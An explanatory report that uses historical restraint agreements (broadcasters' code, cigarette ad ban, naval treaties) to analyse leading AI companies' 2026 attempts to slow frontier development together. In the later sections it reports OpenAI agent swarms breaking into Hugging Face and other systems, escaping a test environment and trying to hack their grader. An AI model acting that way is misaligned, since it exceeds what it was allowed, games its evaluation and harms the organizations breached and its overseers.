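The association enforced the code itself, and the code ended because of an antitrust suit rather than cheating or a new competitor. In June 1979 the U.S. Department of Justice sued, arguing that the code was a conspiracy to restrain trade. On March 3, 1982, Judge Harold Greene held that the rule against advertising two products together was illegal regardless of its purpose or effects. The association then agreed to a settlement, which ended the other limits that November. The association's president, Edward Fritts, called this "a sad day for the American public" (*U.S. removes restriction on adverts*, Papers Past).

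Fritts had a point, since viewers had seen fewer commercials because of the code. But the code also made advertising time scarce, which tends to raise its price, and a company with two products to promote had to buy more of it. Antitrust law protects customers from such agreements, and the stations' customers were the advertisers. Competitors can therefore break the law by agreeing to a restraint that many other people welcome.

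### Cigarettes leave the air

When competitors agree to hold back, legislation can protect the agreement from antitrust suits and cheating. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, tobacco industry spokesman Joseph Cullman told a Senate subcommittee in July 1969 that the industry was willing to end all radio and television cigarette advertising by September 1970. Congress passed a ban that took effect on January 2, 1971.

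The political scientist Gideon Doron argued that the 1971 ban on broadcast cigarette commercials suited the industry. Regulators had required stations that ran the commercials to also give time to anti-smoking messages, and most of those messages ended when the commercials did. Cigarette consumption had been falling before the ban and then began to rise, although the ban may not have been the reason.

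Companies could also hope to save money. If advertising mostly moves smokers from one brand to another, each company has to advertise because the others do, and all of them gain if everyone stops. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) supports the premise about brand switching. It finds that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes before or after the ban, but made the industry more competitive before it.

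The savings did not last, because the ban covered only radio and television, and companies moved their spending to print. Qi (2011), *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, found that total advertising spending fell sharply but passed its old level within five years. The later version of the paper attributes about a quarter of the increase after the ban to learning and the rest to how competition among the companies developed.

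Studies disagree about how the ban affected profits. Share prices offer one clue, since a company's shares should rise if investors expect a new law to make it more profitable. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, examined share prices around the ban and got results that conflicted with an earlier study's. Wooster and Gallet (2005), in *Settling the Smoke*, found that anti-smoking policies between 1964 and 1971 moved share prices by amounts that depended on factors such as a company's market share and how heavily it advertised.

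*Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) finds that smokers switched brands less often after the ban, which would have protected established companies. But smokers also became more sensitive to price, which would have made it harder for companies to charge more.

### Battleships and the rivalry in cruisers

Rivalry moved in much the same way after the Washington Naval Treaty, which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed on February 6, 1922. The treaty itself, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives one of its aims as reducing "the burdens of competition in armament." It limited the total weight of each navy's battleships and battle cruisers:

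| Country | Limit in tons |
|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 |
| France | 175,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each and set separate limits for aircraft carriers. It provided for no inspectors, but battleships are hard to hide, and governments had to tell one another when they started and finished a replacement ship.

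At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22, Japan wanted seven tons of warships for every ten the Americans had, but settled for six. The article *Washington Naval Treaty* explains that American codebreakers were reading Japan's messages, so the American negotiators knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept. Japan still had good reason to sign, because the United States could have built far more ships in an open race. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* says that the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that accepting limits on Japan's fleet would also limit the American one.

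The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that the treaty did not restrict the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but navies treated this maximum as a target and began competing to build cruisers of exactly that size. American sugar refiners had similarly found new ways to compete that their agreement did not cover. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan signed a further treaty extending the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, as described in EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

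The Washington treaty was to last until at least the end of 1936, and any member could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Its leaders now wanted equality with the Americans and British, and many naval officers had come to see the ratio as an insult and a danger. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

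Most navies kept to the Washington treaty's battleship limits for the two years after Japan gave notice to end it, although in a simple repeated game a known end date makes restraint fail from the start. This was perhaps because a battleship takes years to build, so a head start of a few months gave little advantage. France was an exception. It was already in breach when it started another 35,000-ton battleship less than three weeks before the treaty expired. When Britain objected, France pointed out that Britain had made a naval agreement with Germany in 1935. Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty, and its growing fleet gave France a reason to build regardless of what the other parties did.

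### Why some restraints lasted

| Restraint | Who checked | How long it lasted | What ended it or kept it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| International cartels caught since 1990 | Members, often through a trade association | 8 years on average | Antitrust action ended most of them |
| Distillers' television ban | Anyone watching | 48 years | Seagram defected and faced no penalty |
| Responsible Care | Each company checked itself at first | Since 1989 | Members stayed, but improved no faster than non-members |
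| INPO | Visiting inspectors | Since 1979 | A regulator can shut down plants |
| Broadcasters' code | The trade association | 30 years | An antitrust suit ended it |
| Cigarette advertising ban | The government | Since 1971 | The law enforces it |
| Washington Naval Treaty | The other navies | Nearly 15 years | Japan withdrew |

An agreement to hold back can last a long time without being strong. The distillers' ban lasted for decades with no way to punish defectors, probably because few distillers badly wanted to break it until their sales fell. Responsible Care has lasted because it required so little of its members. INPO and the cigarette ban are more impressive because companies had to give something up and could not easily escape.

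Chemical makers and nuclear operators both needed to repair their reputations, but only the nuclear operators faced inspectors who could report them to an authority with the power to close a plant. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from well-informed outsiders. But the comparison can't show that the penalties were decisive, because the nuclear industry also had far fewer companies and less competition between them.

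Good monitoring was not enough by itself, as Seagram's public defection showed. Agreements probably also hold better when they have few members. The 81 cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample had about seven members on average, and many of the larger ones relied on a trade association. But the broadcasters' code, which covered hundreds of stations, lasted longer than a naval treaty among five countries.

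Competitors outside the agreement did more consistent damage. Brewers, Chinese vitamin makers and the German navy put those who held back at a greater disadvantage. Nuclear operators faced little threat from outsiders, because nobody can open a nuclear plant in the United States without a license from the regulator that backs INPO.

### When holding back hurts everyone else

The features that sustain an agreement to hold back work just as well when its purpose is to exploit the public. Trade reports suggest that recent international cartels raised prices by 10 to 100 percent. Makers of graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use in electric furnaces, raised their American prices by more than half in five years.

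Even a restraint that seems to protect the public can harm it. In the early 1950s, cigarette companies competed by hinting that other brands were worse for smokers. The Cato Institute (1986) reprints a Camel advertisement that promised no throat irritation, and argues that such claims constantly reminded people of the unpleasant effects of smoking. Each company hoped to win customers, but together their advertisements were frightening smokers away from cigarettes in general.

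*The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market* finds that these "fear" advertisements lowered the companies' market value in 1953–54. Share returns recovered when the advertisements stopped, at about the time the Federal Trade Commission issued guidelines against them. Returns also improved when the Commission later arranged an end to advertising about tar and nicotine. Many of the claims were misleading, so smokers lost some bad information as well as warnings. The regulators had ended a form of competition that hurt every cigarette company but that none could safely have given up alone.

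## Leading AI companies' attempt to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, many people at the leading AI companies thought they were in a race that no company could safely leave on its own. For three years the companies had been promising to be careful, but several of those promises depended on what their rivals did.

### Promises with an exit

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models before release and share information about risks. That September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. The company committed to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed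 to define how much risk was too much, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

Companies also wrote exceptions into their safety policies in case rivals did not take similar precautions. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the company could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that following its own framework might depend on others adopting something similar. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

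Such clauses resemble the repeated-game strategy of cooperating until another player defects. They protect a company from being the only one held back by its safeguards, but they also mean that one company dropping its safeguards can release all the others from theirs. If each of five companies independently has a 10 percent chance of dropping its safeguards in a given year, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will.

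In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to stop development unilaterally. It had concluded that stopping would achieve little if its competitors carried on. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic still expected to delay development if it was clearly ahead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes a news report in which Anthropic later said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is."

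### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that society might need the option to buy time, but that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration."

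The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In the experiments by Andreoni and colleagues, groups kept a bad norm because their members weren't confident that others were about to abandon it. A public list of names from rival companies can give people some of that confidence, although it shows what employees want, not what their employers will do. Schulman also wanted the companies to start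 designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

In August there seemed to be a lull in frontier AI development. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when the rules require drivers to slow down and forbid overtaking. But the AI companies had no formal agreement. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry standards body to test them.

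### Nine hours on a Saturday

On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

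That incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

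He proposed three measures:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support to be legal.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

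Anthropic committed only to bringing in evaluators. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, also expressed support. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted nine hours for the whole exchange.

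This was a fairly direct test of whether the companies faced a coordination problem. If each of them preferred a slower race and doubted only that the others would join, four public endorsements in one day should have made slowing down much easier. But Altman matched the one measure that a company could adopt alone and without slowing down. The executives had made it more believable that they all wanted restraint, but none of them named a speed, a date or a penalty, or said what would count as a violation.

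### The legal difficulty of agreeing

White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers had mixed reactions. The sharpest came from David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI until March and now co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. He replied that the companies could most easily avoid building superintelligence by agreeing among themselves not to, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

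Amodei had asked the government for a waiver from antitrust law so that the companies could coordinate (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Sacks objected that this would let them form a cartel. He also opposed any system of official approval that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

His advice is hard to follow as he gave it. A company may slow down by itself, but an agreement among leading rivals to do so is the kind of arrangement that regulators examine under antitrust law. Altman thought the companies needed no exemption. If he was right, the law was a smaller obstacle than Amodei supposed, and the lack of an agreement needs another explanation.

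On September 18, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes their argument that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which makes a subscription worth less. The plaintiffs cite the exchange of September 12 and the July statement as evidence.

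The plaintiffs object to private companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, but they accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety or ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving safety to self-serving private agreements is itself a danger to human survival.

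To win, the plaintiffs must prove there was an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behavior by companies is not enough by itself. The defendants' most obvious answer is therefore that their endorsements committed them to nothing, as their critics also say. Whatever happens to the suit, it gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep promises about speed vague. The American broadcasters' code ended similarly, when advertisers' interests prevailed over an arrangement that many viewers liked.

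### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control. Each company should:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into other systems
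- have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no legal requirements but left open the possibility of laws later. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

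A company could satisfy all four layers while developing AI as fast as it could. The controls might still slow it down if an auditor found a serious fault and the board insisted on repairs before training continued. But the accord sets no standard for how serious a fault must be and no penalty for ignoring an auditor. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start," while Sacks welcomed it as the companies accepting responsibility.

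### What embedded evaluators can check

Amodei considers embedded evaluators essential because any promise about pace would otherwise be hard to verify. The evaluators would look at how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. He compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. By mid-November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had made such arrangements with METR.

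A slowdown is easier to sustain when cheating is discovered quickly. An evaluator working inside a company could notice a secret training run within days, while a rival might not learn of it until the resulting model appeared months later. But the evaluator can report that the company went too fast only if the company has promised to stay below a certain speed.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) rejects the idea that the industry can police itself at all. Karpf's newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) takes up the comparison with banks. Bank supervisors have influence because a government can punish a bank that ignores them, and METR has no such authority behind it. American nuclear operators made the same kind of arrangement work, but they had a regulator that could close their plants. Publicity is a weaker penalty, but it still matters to companies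 that need to recruit researchers and reassure customers. Sacks also questioned whether METR was independent enough of Anthropic to do the job.

### Pauses, launches and money

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training for the second time that year after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment, according to a Fortune headline. At the end of the month it scrapped the release of its latest model, Astra, over safety concerns. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed the company by weeks to months. By then, OpenAI's agents had entered systems including an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and the company had notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity.

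These delays are weak evidence of restraint. A company whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers has its own reasons to stop, including lawsuits and lost customers. Restraint in the sense of a joint agreement means giving up something profitable, and a model that is not safe to sell may not have been profitable. The cancellation also did not keep the Astra line off the market for long, as OpenAI introduced a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

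On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent and persistent, including a personal assistant. Basu notes that during Altman's presentation, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions." Yet the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

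Anthropic went ahead with plans for its own listing. In its leaked prospectus, it laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Karpf argues that Amodei was very concerned about these risks, but not enough to delay the listing. Amodei could answer that a company has to pay to stay at the frontier if it wants to influence it. But shareholders who bought in at such a price would expect growth, so the listing could make it harder for Anthropic to slow down later.

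### Bargaining, or asking for real limits

Sacks thought the companies were using safety to bargain for exemptions from antitrust law and liability. *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports his September 14 interview with Bloomberg. He said that making safe products was a basic duty and that the companies should not ask for exemptions in exchange for it. He also called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. He was open to narrower rules on transparency and auditing, as long as the auditors had no ties to the companies they audited.

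Companies that are ahead have something to gain from a general slowdown. If everyone slows by the same proportion, the order stays the same and challengers have a harder time catching up. Amodei himself says an advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it.

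Amodei's proposals in November fit this suspicion less well. His essay outlined American legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader effort to pace frontier AI development. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also argued that companies that complied with the law should still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much else in the essay, strongly agrees on both points.

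A company that wanted only to protect itself would more likely ask for one weak national law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. That counts against Sacks's charge, at least for Anthropic. But the proposals could still favor Anthropic, because it already does some of what they would require and its rivals would have to catch up.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken voluntary steps toward all this and hoped to formalize them over time. He still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, but he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Ten weeks after the September endorsements, he was asking Congress for speed limits, which suggests that the companies had not managed to set any themselves.

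The executives seem to want a slower race, and some of them have accepted costs and scrutiny they could have avoided. There is much less evidence that any of them has held back a profitable advance to keep to the same pace as the others. Their response to a bill that really limited how fast they could develop AI would be better evidence of what they want. A company that sincerely wanted restraint but feared its rivals should support such a bill, since it would bind them too, while one that wanted favorable rules should support the audits and try to weaken the limit.

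Legislation could also penalize defectors and would make a shared limit lawful, neither of which the companies can do on their own. The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising made such a limit lawful for the tobacco industry. But legislation takes time. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

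### How far a lead over China can stretch

Because no American law binds Chinese developers, Amodei limited his own proposal in September. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his argument that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, he argued, China could pull ahead, run the same risks with less care, and gain the power to dominate democracies militarily.

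Suppose American companies are six months ahead and would otherwise advance at the same speed as Chinese ones. Their lead lasts a year if they slow to half speed and two years if they slow to three-quarters speed. In both cases, by the time the Chinese companies catch up, the American companies have given up six months of progress and can't keep going slower without falling behind.

Amodei hoped pacing would gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels, but Parrack puts the American lead in research at only a few months. On those figures, the lead allows less time than Amodei hoped to gain.

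Parrack replies that the lead in research is the wrong thing to measure. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast once AI systems do much of the work. Faster research adds to the time available. Let L be the American lead and D the distance from the American frontier to some critical level of ability, both measured in months of progress at Chinese speed, and let a be how many times faster the Americans can go. They can then arrive later than they otherwise would, without China arriving first, by up to:

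L + D(1 − 1/a)

If the Americans would need 19 months to reach the critical level at Chinese speed, they could reach it in 10 months at their own. China, which is six months further back, would need 25 months. The Americans could therefore take 15 months longer than necessary and still not be overtaken. If both countries moved at the same speed, a would be 1 and the formula would give only the original six months.

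Parrack adds that pacing might not slow development much if it prevents the accidents that have forced OpenAI to stop. Even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many of them.

The calculation assumes that China cannot take what American companies develop. Chinese developers could train models on the outputs of American ones, copy research secrets or steal a finished model, and Parrack accepts that any of these could erase much of the lead overnight. He thinks a slower pace would give American companies time to improve their security. The advantage in computing also depends on continued export controls on advanced chips. Amodei supports those controls, and his November essay endorses the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, according to Mowshowitz. By then Amodei was also arguing that the American advantage was large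 enough to allow reasonable precautions, a more relaxed position than he seemed to hold in September.

Bauschard doubts that "the lead" is a single quantity, because one country may have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots in its factories. He also warns that a large American lead might frighten China into acting before it was too late, for example against Taiwan. This is preemption again, by a government instead of a firm. An American slowdown could therefore make China less likely to take drastic action, as well as giving it time to catch up. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, considers only the time China would gain.

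Which effect is stronger depends on how China responds, and there is little evidence of that so far. In September, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed the move. A hotline could keep one government from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, much as better information reduces false alarms in Green and Porter's model of cartels. It would not limit how fast either country develops AI or let either inspect what the other is building.
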